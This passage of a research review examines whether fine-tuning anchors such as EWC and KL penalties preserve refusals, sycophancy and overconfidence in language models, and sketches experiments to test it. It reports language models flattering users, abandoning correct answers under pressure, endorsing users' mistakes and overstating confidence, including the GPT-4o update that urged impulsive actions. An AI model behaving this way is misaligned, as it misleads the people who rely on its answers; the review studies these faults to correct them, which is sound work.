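EWC assigns each parameter its own importance weight. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) tried to target refusals more precisely in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, is designed to restrict movement along the directions in parameter space that most affect refusals.

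Das and colleagues first computed the empirical Fisher matrix and found its eigenvectors, which are directions in parameter space. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how sensitive the loss is to movement along it. They then moved the model along individual eigenvectors and recorded how its refusal rate changed. Directions with large eigenvalues changed refusals most, so they chose enough of the top directions to cover a set share of the sum of the eigenvalues, such as 80%.

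LoRA training produces a change in the weights, $\Delta W$. AlignGuard-LoRA splits this change into a part that lies along the chosen directions, $\Delta W_A$, and a remainder, $\Delta W_T$. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_A \lVert F^{1/2} \Delta W_A \rVert^2 + \lambda_T \lVert H^{1/2} \Delta W_T \rVert^2 + \lambda_{NC} \, C(\Delta W_A, \Delta W_T)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the new task. The second is an anchoring penalty like EWC's, applied only to the chosen directions. In Das and colleagues' example, one direction has a Fisher value of 9 and another has 1, so the penalty for moving the same distance is nine times as large along the first. The third term keeps the remaining change stable, with $H$ as an optional set of weights.

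The last term, $C$, discourages the two parts of the update from interfering with each other. One half penalises large changes from both parts to the same weights, and the other half penalises the parts for pointing in similar directions. The method defines $\Delta W_A$ as a projection and $\Delta W_T$ as the remainder, so the two are always at right angles. As written, the second penalty should therefore be zero throughout training, yet Das and colleagues report that removing that penalty makes refusals less stable.

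Das and colleagues mainly test AlignGuard-LoRA on DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts that they compiled. Before training, a Llama 3 model refused 91.3% of the harmful prompts. It refused 71.4% after ordinary LoRA training on summarisation and 92.3% after training with AlignGuard-LoRA. They describe this as a 50% reduction in drift, which doesn't match the refusal rates. Ordinary training lowered the rate by 19.9 points, so halving that loss would have left it at about 81%, but with AlignGuard-LoRA it ended one point above where it started.

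DriftCheck also somewhat favours the method, because Das and colleagues used it both to confirm which directions affect refusals and to measure the result. It is poorly suited to finding over-refusal. Its harmless prompts come from a general knowledge test and include questions such as who discovered penicillin, so a model could pass that half easily and still refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

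It is also unclear which behaviour set the importance weights, because the main description calls the loss behind the Fisher matrix the "task loss" and does not name the dataset. If that loss came from the new task, the largest eigenvalues would mark the directions that the new task was most sensitive to, and the penalty would restrict the changes that the task needs. The check on DriftCheck shows that movement along those directions also changes refusals, but not that the directions matter only for refusals.

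Das and colleagues found that the anchor model failed to refuse 8.7% of the 5,000 harmful prompts in DriftCheck. AlignGuard-LoRA has no term that distinguishes these failures from correct refusals. The researchers acknowledge that refusals are only one part of safety, and they list factual calibration and a model's awareness of its own ignorance among the things their method does not yet address. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method would preserve overconfidence.

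### Why refusals can drift despite protection

Springer and colleagues argue that any defence based on a fixed set of sensitive directions is fragile. If refusals depend on $d$ directions out of $n$, a random update has only about $d/n$ of its squared length in those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and a billion parameters, that share is one in a million, so a random update should do little damage. But harmless fine-tuning often damages refusals, so its updates can't be behaving like random ones.

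Their explanation is that training follows a curved path. Write $g$ for the gradient of the new task's loss at the start of training. After a short time $t$, the parameters have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^A \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term is the initial direction, which may avoid the sensitive directions completely. The second term describes how the gradient changes along the way, and this change can bend the path towards the sensitive directions.

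A model with two parameters shows the effect. Let $x$ affect only the new task and $y$ affect refusals, and let the new task's loss be $-x - xy$. Both parameters start at zero. The first step changes only $x$, because the loss has no slope in $y$ while $x$ is zero. Once $x$ is positive, raising $y$ lowers the loss too. After a short training time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $t^2/2$. The damage to refusals is proportional to $y^2$, so it grows as $t^4$, and training for twice as long does 16 times as much damage.

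Springer and colleagues prove this fourth-power law under three conditions. Refusals must depend on a few sharply curved directions, the initial gradient must be nearly orthogonal to them, and the curvature of the new loss must bend the training path towards them. The law applies early in training, where it gives a lower bound on the damage. It could explain why refusals sometimes seem to collapse suddenly after appearing stable.

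Springer and colleagues conclude that current defences are fundamentally insufficient, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem describes gradient descent with no defence. In the two-parameter model, a defence that removed the $y$ component from every update would keep $y$ at zero forever. They reply that the sensitive directions rotate as the model changes, so the defence would need to keep finding them. This concern is reasonable, but it is separate from the fourth-power law.

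The main text doesn't test EWC, which pulls harder the further a protected parameter moves, unlike a rule that only checks the initial direction. In the two-parameter model, an EWC penalty on $y$ with $\lambda F = 10$ slows the drift but doesn't stop it. At $t = 1$, $y$ reaches about 0.09, compared with 0.54 without the penalty.

The experiments support part of the theory. Springer and colleagues computed approximate Fisher matrices from 100 safe replies in the BeaverTails dataset and found that a few directions dominated, as their first condition requires. Measuring the third condition, the effect of curvature, would have taken too much computation, so they calculated an overlap score, $\Delta W^\top F \Delta W$, for each fine-tuned model instead. This score is essentially EWC's penalty with a fuller matrix, so their experiment also tests whether that kind of penalty correlates with harm.

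When they trained all the parameters, the score mostly separated harmful from harmless datasets. One exception was the set of 100 selected Alpaca examples, which did great damage but did not score clearly higher. With LoRA, the score did not reliably track harm. Alssum and colleagues and Das and colleagues both used LoRA, so this is a serious reason to doubt protection based on Fisher information in their setting. It may also help explain why EWC did so little to preserve refusals during maths training.

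The theory also assumes that the starting model is already right. Springer and colleagues measure a model's alignment by the probability it gives to ideal replies, and assume that the starting model's probabilities match the ideal ones exactly. The loss of alignment then equals the KL divergence from the starting model, so every change in the model's outputs counts as damage. Huszár's justification of EWC rests on a similar assumption.

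The assumption fails for a model like Das and colleagues' anchor, which did not refuse 8.7% of harmful prompts. Training it to refuse those too would move its outputs away from the old ones and raise the KL divergence, so the improvement would be measured as harm. Springer and colleagues say their main results hold under weaker conditions. They also measured their starting models, whose harmfulness scores of 1.24 and 1.11 were close to the minimum. But those scores come from harmful requests, not from the BeaverTails replies used to compute the Fisher matrix, and they would not reveal over-refusal.

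### Using the training history as a guide

*Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier method for keeping instruction tuning and training on human preferences from undoing each other. The method splits both datasets into parts and alternates between the two. While the model trains on one kind of data, a modified EWC penalty that doesn't use the Fisher information protects what it learned from the other.

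To save computation, they grouped the parameters into units and based each unit's importance on how far it had moved during earlier training:

$$F_i = F_{\max} \, \frac{e^{C_i}}{\sum_j e^{C_j}}$$

Here $C_i$ is the average squared change of the weights in unit $i$, and $F_{\max}$ sets the overall scale. The importance values therefore come from the training examples, without a separate pass over reference data. A unit whose weights changed a lot to learn a fault would count as more important than one whose weights hardly changed.

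In practice, the formula may give almost every unit the same importance, which would make the method close to the uniform penalty. If the weights in a unit move by 0.01 on average, $C_i$ is about 0.0001 and $e^{C_i}$ is about 1.0001, while a unit that doesn't move at all gets a value of 1.

The penalty still seemed to help. In a dialogue test with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to reference answers 60.1% of the time with the penalty and 54.8% without it. Human raters scored a larger model's accuracy at 7.77 after instruction training, 7.13 after ordinary preference training and 7.80 with the hybrid method. This is some evidence that the method preserved a real strength, although alternating between datasets may explain part of the result. The ratings covered general test questions, not the answers that had determined the importance weights.

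### An anchor with a known fault

*Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robotics study, comes closer to testing what happens when developers know that the anchor model is faulty. It uses OmniVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that plans a robot's path from camera images and a goal. The researchers trained the model in two stages to give people more room than objects and to avoid collisions.

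The first stage used street scenes in which pedestrians had been replaced with objects such as bins or traffic cones. The model learned to leave more space for a person than for an object in the same position, and its accuracy on a test of this distinction rose from 52.8% to 96.0%. But it was bad at keeping its distance, and slightly worse than before, with near-collisions rising from 2,460 to 2,580 in 4,902 test frames.

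This model was the anchor for the second stage, in which the robot learned to slow down, steer away or stop when a collision was likely. EWC protected the earlier training. Wang and colleagues first computed its importance weights only on safe frames, then added weights from the pairs of scenes with people and objects. The table shows the effect of adding each kind of protection.

| Protection during the second stage | Near-collisions | Accuracy on social test |
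|---|---|---|
| None | 1,593 | 74% |
| EWC with safe frames | 671 | 87% |
| Also freezing a middle layer | 374 | 84% |
| Also EWC with person–object pairs | 334 | 93% |

The second stage removed most of the near-collisions while keeping almost all of the social skill. Fewer near-collisions remained with EWC than without it, which the simple formula doesn't predict, since the penalty resists change. The likely reason is that EWC kept the correction from damaging behaviour that was already safe. Without EWC, the second stage made 25% of the safe frames worse, compared with 3.6% for the full method.

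The training opposed the fault strongly by giving dangerous frames five to ten times the usual weight. Computing the importance weights on safe frames may also have helped, because it left out the situations in which the robot most needed to change. But the study didn't compare these weights with ones computed on all frames, so it doesn't show how much this choice contributed.

Selecting safe frames also did not guarantee that the protected behaviour was safe. A frame counted as safe if the recorded robot, which a person was driving, stayed at least 0.3 metres from obstacles over the next second or so. This criterion describes the situation and the human driver's path, not the path the anchor model would have chosen. The importance weights also use squared gradients of a loss. If that loss compares the model's path with the human driver's, the frames on which the model was most wrong contribute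 most to the penalty, as in the empirical Fisher.

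## Would an anchor preserve sycophancy and miscalibration in a language model?

Developers usually anchor RLHF to the model that has just finished instruction tuning, while a customer who adapts a finished chat model to a new task would anchor to that chat model. Either anchor can pass on sycophancy or overconfidence only if it already has that fault, and the two faults seem to enter at somewhat different stages of training.

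### How sycophantic are the anchors?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. In one test, SycEval, the model answers a maths or medical question and the user then disputes the answer with increasing force. The score is the share of responses in which the model gives up a correct answer. In an opinion test, users describe their background and beliefs and ask which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored those beliefs would side with the user about half the time. The last test, ELEPHANT, measures social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

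| Test | Model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
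| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

All three models were already sycophantic after instruction tuning. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. For models like these, the usual RLHF anchor is therefore already sycophantic before RLHF begins.

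OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. DPO also has an anchor, because its loss compares the new model's probability for each reply with the reference model's, as *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) explains. None of the six scores for these two models moved by more than 7.2 points during DPO. An anchor that preserves sycophancy would produce this pattern, but so would preference data that only weakly encouraged or discouraged sycophancy. Yang and colleagues didn't vary the strength of the anchor, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

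Human preferences could still be a cause of the sycophancy. Much of the instruction-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had themselves been through preference training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sycophancy may have entered that way.

### What do human ratings reward?

The usual explanation of sycophancy comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities.

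Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for the same preference in reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 replies to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several replies, having more replies to pick from increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. That may be why preference training had such mixed effects on the models that Yang and colleagues tested.

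Shapira and colleagues also derive how far a given reward can move an anchored model. Suppose that the anchor endorses a user's mistake with probability $p$, and that the reward for endorsing exceeds the reward for correcting by $\Delta r$. For weak rewards and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the change in the probability is about

$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta r}{\beta}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the anchor endorses the mistake almost always or almost never. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward half a point higher for the correction, training lowers a 50% rate of endorsing the mistake to 38%, but it lowers a 90% rate only to 85%, and a 99% rate stays above 98%.

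One proposed remedy lowers the reward for agreement just enough to stop preference training from making the model more sycophantic than its anchor. Where the original reward favours agreement, the corrected model endorses the user's mistakes exactly as often as the anchor did, so the anchor's sycophancy remains.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

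The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the causes.

Before release, the model had done well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy. A developer could easily choose such a model as the anchor for the next round of training, and the penalty would then keep the new model close to the sycophantic one.

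OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and then went back to an earlier version of the model. Neither step corrected the faulty model through further training, so the episode doesn't show how hard that would have been.

### Confidence before and after post-training

Overconfidence rises more clearly after pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pre-trained models with the chat versions their developers made from them. It used MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, and took the probability a model gave each option as its confidence in that option.

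They calculated the calibration error by sorting these confidences into ten bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. A model that was always 90% confident and right 70% of the time would have an error of 20 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, pre-trained | Accuracy, chat | Calibration error, pre-trained | Calibration error, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
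| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

Every chat model was more accurate and worse calibrated than its pre-trained version. Training caused most of the loss of calibration, though the chat format added about 2.7 points on average.

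When the models also output their confidence as a percentage, the average calibration error was 39 points for the pre-trained models and 61 for the chat models. These figures look worse partly because the researchers asked about all four options in turn, so a model that output 100% confidence for every option would have an error of 75 points.

This comparison covers all training after pre-training, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from preference training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks confident errors through the separate stages in two families of models, including Tülu 3, and reports that preference training and later reinforcement learning increased them by up to 13.7 times. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) points to the reward models, which often favour confident replies whether or not they are right, according to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

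The choice of anchor therefore matters more for confidence than for sycophancy. An anchor taken before preference training may be sycophantic but still fairly well calibrated. If so, a penalty could help prevent overconfidence. A finished chat model is likely to have both faults.

Further training can repair calibration, at least without an anchor. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning, on examples from seven tasks. Supervised training reduced its calibration error to 3.4 points, but DPO and more reinforcement learning on the same data did not give the same benefit. How well the model retained its accuracy depended on the examples. Training on the original answers to a set of school maths problems lowered its accuracy on them from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas training on answers it had generated itself raised it to 94.6%.

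Some repairs change no parameters, so an anchoring penalty can't obstruct them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence reduced the calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on how they asked.

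### Does sycophancy share its weights with honest agreement?

A model agrees sycophantically when it accepts a false claim that it would otherwise reject. EWC will resist a correction to this behavior more strongly if honest agreement with true claims depends on the same weights, as in the earlier shared-weight example.

Researchers have mostly looked for an answer in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. They average the activations separately over examples with and without a behaviour, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with that behaviour. A cosine similarity near 1 means two directions are almost the same, and one near 0 means they are unrelated.

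Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, applied this to arithmetic and simple facts that the models could demonstrably get right. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and honest agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. Exaggerated praise had a separate direction throughout. The researchers could change one behaviour with little effect on the others by adding one of the directions from the later layers to the activations, a technique called steering.

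*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared sycophancy with truthfulness in Gemma-3 and also found them largely separable. Attention heads carry information between words, and about a third of the 32 most informative heads were the same for both. Steering towards truthfulness made the model's answers more accurate but did little to stop it from changing them under pressure.

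In other experiments, it was harder to change one kind of agreement alone. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of each topic, for example that the Earth is flat and that it is round. On seven topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs, the model tended to agree with whichever side the user took. Steering against agreement reduced this sycophantic agreement by 89%, but also reduced agreement with correct statements of fact by 14%. The activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in clearly different regions, yet the steering direction overlapped equally with both.

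*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar link across models. It compared how often a model adopted an answer the user endorsed with how often it adopted one from a source described as reliable. The two rates had a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models, so models that adopted fewer user-endorsed answers also tended to adopt fewer from sources described as reliable.

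These findings are compatible. A model may represent the two kinds of agreement separately in its middle layers, but a crude intervention or a general tendency to accept what the prompt says could still affect both. Training is less crude than steering because it can adjust each layer differently.

None of this measures what EWC protects, because EWC assigns importance to individual parameters, and one parameter can contribute to many directions of activity. The near-identical directions in the early layers suggest that parameters there serve both sycophantic and honest agreement, but a correction might leave those parameters alone and change later layers instead. A more direct test would compute the Fisher information separately on each kind of agreement and check how much the sets of high-importance parameters overlap.

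### How much does targeted training remove?

Several methods try to change only the parts of a model that seem responsible for sycophancy. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) ranked attention heads by their effect on sycophantic answers, trained the highest-ranked ones and froze the rest.

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) instead trained about 3% of the neurons in selected layers. Their loss also included a KL penalty that kept the model's outputs close to those of what they call a clean model. If the clean model is the original Gemma model, their experiment is close to the one in question here, since they corrected a sycophantic language model while anchoring it to the original, though they used a penalty on outputs instead of EWC.

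Before the correction, Gemma-2-2B chose the sycophantic answer on 91% of questions about language technology and 90% of questions about philosophy. Afterwards, both figures were 50%. But on political questions the rate rose from 50% to 80%, and the model was no less sycophantic on a small open-ended test.

Scores so close to 50% are also ambiguous, because each question had two options and a model that had learned to ignore the question and always pick the first could score about 50% as well. The experiment shows that a correction can have a large effect despite a KL penalty, but not how much the penalty reduced that effect, because the reported comparisons don't vary its strength. When O'Brien and colleagues tried the attention-head method on the same model, its rate on the language technology questions fell only from 91% to 90%.

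Changing the reward can help too. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, gave separate rewards for resisting pressure, for using the supplied evidence and for getting the facts right, among other things. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on a kind of pressure that was not in the training.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) penalised a model's reliance on a sycophancy direction during DPO, which stopped sycophancy from increasing and kept the other benefits of the training. Filtering the training data did not help, apparently because very few examples looked sycophantic on their own. A developer who screened old training examples to keep sycophancy out of EWC's reference data might have the same difficulty.

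### A model that says 90% and is right 70% of the time

In the one-weight model, a probability of 90% corresponds to a weight of about 2.20 and a probability of 70% to a weight of about 0.85. Correcting the overconfidence therefore means moving the weight by 1.35. With a Fisher information of 0.09, EWC charges

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \times 0.09 \times 1.35^2 \approx 0.08\lambda$$

If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same move would have made it miscalibrated, and the penalty would still have been $0.08\lambda$.

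In this example, though, EWC penalizes introducing overconfidence more than removing it. The importance weight is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 for a model that assigns a probability of 70%. Moving a calibrated model from 70% up to 90% therefore incurs a penalty of about $0.19\lambda$, more than twice the penalty for moving an overconfident model from 90% down to 70%.

The penalty for correcting more extreme overconfidence is even smaller. A model that assigns a probability of 99% has to move its weight by 3.75 to reach 70%, but its Fisher information is only 0.0099, so the penalty is about $0.07\lambda$. Output anchoring, by contrast, penalizes the larger change more.

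The table shows where a correction ends if the new data are right 70% of the time. The output anchor is from Learning without Forgetting, with $T = 1$.

| Anchor's confidence | Penalty | Confidence after correction, $\lambda = 1$ | Confidence after correction, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | EWC | 78.3% | 88.0% |
| 90% | Output anchor | 80.0% | 88.2% |
| 99% | EWC | 73.5% | 91.7% |
| 99% | Output anchor | 84.5% | 96.4% |

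The model that began at 99% ends up closer to the truth than the one that began at 90% when the EWC penalty is weak, but both remain badly overconfident when it is strong.

EWC could lose its advantage if it uses the empirical Fisher. If the labels agree with the model 70% of the time, the importance weight rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and the correction with $\lambda = 1$ stops at 83.8%. EWC could also lose its advantage because a language model's confidence on one subject probably depends on weights that serve many other answers. Some of those answers are hesitant and have high Fisher information, so they would add to the protection of the overconfident ones.

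The example also treats the probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it. When a chat model writes "I'm 90% sure", those words are themselves an output, and how strongly EWC protects them depends on how consistently the model writes "90%". The Fisher information for that statement is low if the model almost always writes "90%" and higher if it varies between "80%" and "90%".

### The missing experiment

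No one appears to have published an experiment that anchored a sycophantic language model with EWC and then tried to correct it, and probably no one has done so with an overconfident model. The claim that EWC would preserve these faults is therefore an inference from the formula, from experiments with image and text classifiers, and from evidence that the models likely to be used as anchors have these faults. The closest test with EWC is the fact-checking study by Thorne and Vlachos, in which the model still learned most of the correction.

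*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) is closer in subject. Africa and Mani gave open models various faults, then used seven methods to train them to be consistent with their own outputs, without correct labels. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, whereas a neutral procedure would have reduced it in about half. Some other faults usually became weaker. Africa and Mani suggest that this kind of training reinforces stable faults and suppresses fragile ones.

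Consistency training is not an anchoring penalty, but like Learning without Forgetting, it uses a model's own behaviour as the target. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used the model's answer to a neutral question as the target for the same question with a user's wrong suggestion added. This can reduce sycophancy when the model answers the neutral question correctly and gets it wrong only when the user pushes a wrong answer.

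A direct test of EWC could borrow much from Africa and Mani, who created sycophantic models by training them on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model confirmed it. Many of the models then confirmed wrong answers too. For a fair comparison, researchers would train a twin from the same starting point on the same problems, but with the user wrong half the time and the model correcting the mistakes. For miscalibration, one twin would learn to state 90% confidence on questions it gets right 70% of the time, and the other would learn to state 70%.

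The main comparison would train each twin towards the other's behaviour, using the same number of examples and the same $\lambda$. The sycophantic model would learn to correct users, and the honest one would learn to confirm their mistakes. If EWC protects behaviour whether or not it is correct, it should reduce both changes by a similar amount. The twins would need to be equally confident at the start, since the Fisher information depends on confidence. Training both again without the penalty would show how easily each behaviour changes on its own.

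Researchers need to test a wide range of penalty strengths. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) used EWC while teaching a model Lithuanian. Without a penalty, the model's accuracy on language benchmarks dropped sharply, while the strongest penalties left the model almost unchanged. It kept its mathematical ability when $\lambda$ was above a million, but that number won't apply if the Fisher information is computed differently. To compare EWC with a uniform penalty or an output anchor, researchers should choose strengths that preserve the same accuracy on ordinary questions.

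Researchers should also compute the importance weights on different reference sets of the same size. One set could contain only neutral questions, another could add cases in which the user is right, and another could add cases in which the user is wrong and the model gives in. Leaving out the faulty cases should help the correction only slightly if sycophantic and honest agreement share most of their model weights, but a great deal if they use mostly separate ones.

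To measure the correction, researchers would count how often the model still confirms a wrong answer, including on subjects outside the training. O'Brien and colleagues' political questions show why those subjects matter. To measure retention, they would record accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions and how often the model still agrees with a user who is right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) ran a useful version of this second check. It took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, had the user tentatively suggest the right answer, and counted how often the model accepted it. With the best-balanced method, the acceptance rate was between 65% and 80%, depending on the model. For the overconfident twin, the corresponding measures are calibration error and accuracy.

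The core of the experiment would take 180 training runs, 90 for each twin, to cover three sets of reference data and six penalty strengths with five repetitions. That is feasible with models of a few billion parameters, since Africa and Mani created 108 faulty models for their study. Because a few hours of training may produce a shallower fault than the one in a commercial chat model, the researchers should repeat the correction on a released model that is already sycophantic. They would have no honest twin for it, but they could still measure how much of the correction survives as $\lambda$ rises.

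## What would a penalty that takes correctness into account require?

Anchoring methods keep a model close to its predecessor whether or not the predecessor was right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) criticizes both weight consolidation and training a new model to copy an old one's outputs for this. The paper sought to make a new image classifier copy the old one only where the old one was right. An anchoring penalty that did this for sycophancy or overconfidence would need five things, each addressing a failure described earlier.

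| Failure | What the penalty needs |
|---|---|
| A false answer and a true one with the same probabilities get the same importance weights | A correctness signal from outside the model |
| People judge answers, but the penalty acts on parameters | A way to trace judged behaviour to parameters |
| A weight that serves both honest and flattering answers resists change even if the flattering ones count for nothing | Enough separation between good and bad behaviour |
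| A squared penalty resists repairs as firmly as damage | Permission to improve |
| No developer can judge everything a language model does | A rule for behaviour that nobody has judged |

### A correctness score in the Fisher information

The simplest way to bring in a correctness signal is to multiply each input's contribution to the Fisher information by a score $c(x)$ between 0 and 1:

$$F^c_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\left[\, c(x) \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^A}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big|_{\theta = \theta^A}\right)^2\right]\right]$$

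A score of 1 means the anchor model behaves correctly on input $x$, and a score of 0 means it behaves wrongly. If every score is 1, the formula gives the ordinary Fisher information. The formula still divides by the total number of inputs, so lowering one input's score doesn't strengthen the protection of the others.

The score has to apply to the input as a whole, because scoring each possible answer separately has the opposite of the intended effect in the one-weight model. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and only the true answer counts. If "yes" is true, the importance weight is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.009$. If "yes" is false, the weight is $0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.081$. The false "yes" gets nine times as much protection because the correct answer, "no", has a low probability and therefore a large gradient. If the whole input is instead scored by $c(x)$, the anchor model's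 probability of answering correctly, the weight is 0.081 when "yes" is true and 0.009 when it is false.

Using a judge's corrections as labels in the empirical Fisher can't replace the score, because labels that contradict the model strengthen the protection of its errors. A few such labels can dominate the penalty. Wiest trained small networks on 512 points after flipping 5% of the labels, and the flipped examples supplied 78% of the total importance.

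The effect of the scores depends on which weights the fault uses. In the earlier example, honest answers contribute 4 to a weight's importance and flattering answers contribute 1. Scoring the flattering inputs at 0 is equivalent to leaving them out, so the share of a correction that gets through rises only from one sixth to one fifth. If a weight serves only the flattery, its importance falls to 0 and the whole correction gets through, up from half.

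### Tracing a judged answer to parameters

The formula uses gradients to trace behaviour, so its result depends on which inputs someone has judged. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four published methods for finding the part of a model responsible for refusing harmful requests. They ran each method on ten sets of requests and measured the overlap as the share of selected parameters or neurons that appeared in all ten results. For three of the methods, the overlap was mostly between 28% and 72%, though in one case it was 1%. The researchers could not reproduce the fourth method's results.

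This measure is strict because it excludes a parameter that is missing from just one dataset's result, so any two of the ten results could still agree quite well. But when the researchers also removed the parts that ordinary requests rely on, the overlap fell sharply, for example from 62% to 16% for a method that selects neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The parts used only for refusals were the hardest to identify consistently. If the same is true of sycophancy, scores from judged arithmetic questions might loosen the penalty on the wrong parameters for a model that flatters people about their business plans.

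*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) proposes a measure that could help with the search. It divides the squared effect of an internal feature on a chosen objective by how much changing that feature alters the model's outputs, as measured by Fisher information. If the objective is to reduce sycophancy, a high ratio would point to a change that removes much of the fault with little disturbance to the outputs. The paper suggests using this ratio to choose which features to examine in audits of sycophancy.

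Even with perfect tracing, EWC would lose information by averaging over inputs. As Wiest points out, one average per parameter can hide sensitivity confined to certain inputs, and weighting the inputs differently afterwards can't recover it.

### How much do good and bad behaviour overlap?

In their original work on EWC, Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced a measure called Fisher overlap, which could help a developer estimate whether good and bad behaviour are separate enough. The developer computes the Fisher information for each behaviour and divides each set of values by its total, so that both add up to 1. For the diagonal version that EWC uses, the overlap is then

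$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \sqrt{\hat{F}_{1,i} \, \hat{F}_{2,i}}$$

The overlap ranges from 0, when the two behaviours depend on different weights, to 1, when they depend on the same weights in the same proportions. Suppose honest answers depend on only one weight, while flattery depends equally on that weight and one other. The overlap is $\sqrt{1 \times 0.5}$, or about 0.71. If flattery instead depends equally on that weight and ten others, the overlap falls to about 0.30.

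The measure leaves out the overall size of each behaviour's Fisher information, so a developer would also need the original totals. The overlap is the same whether honest answers contribute 4 or 400 to the shared weight, even though 400 would make that weight far harder to move.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how much pairs of shuffled-digit tasks overlap in the weights they depend on. When they shuffled only a small square in the middle of each image, the two tasks were similar and depended on similar weights throughout the network. When they shuffled almost the whole image, the overlap was smaller in the early layers but remained high near the output, where both tasks use the same ten labels.

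Honest and sycophantic agreement have similar inputs and outputs, so by analogy their Fisher overlap could be high throughout a language model. But Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the activity associated with each kind of agreement separates in later layers. Computing the overlap layer by layer would show whether the weights separate there too.

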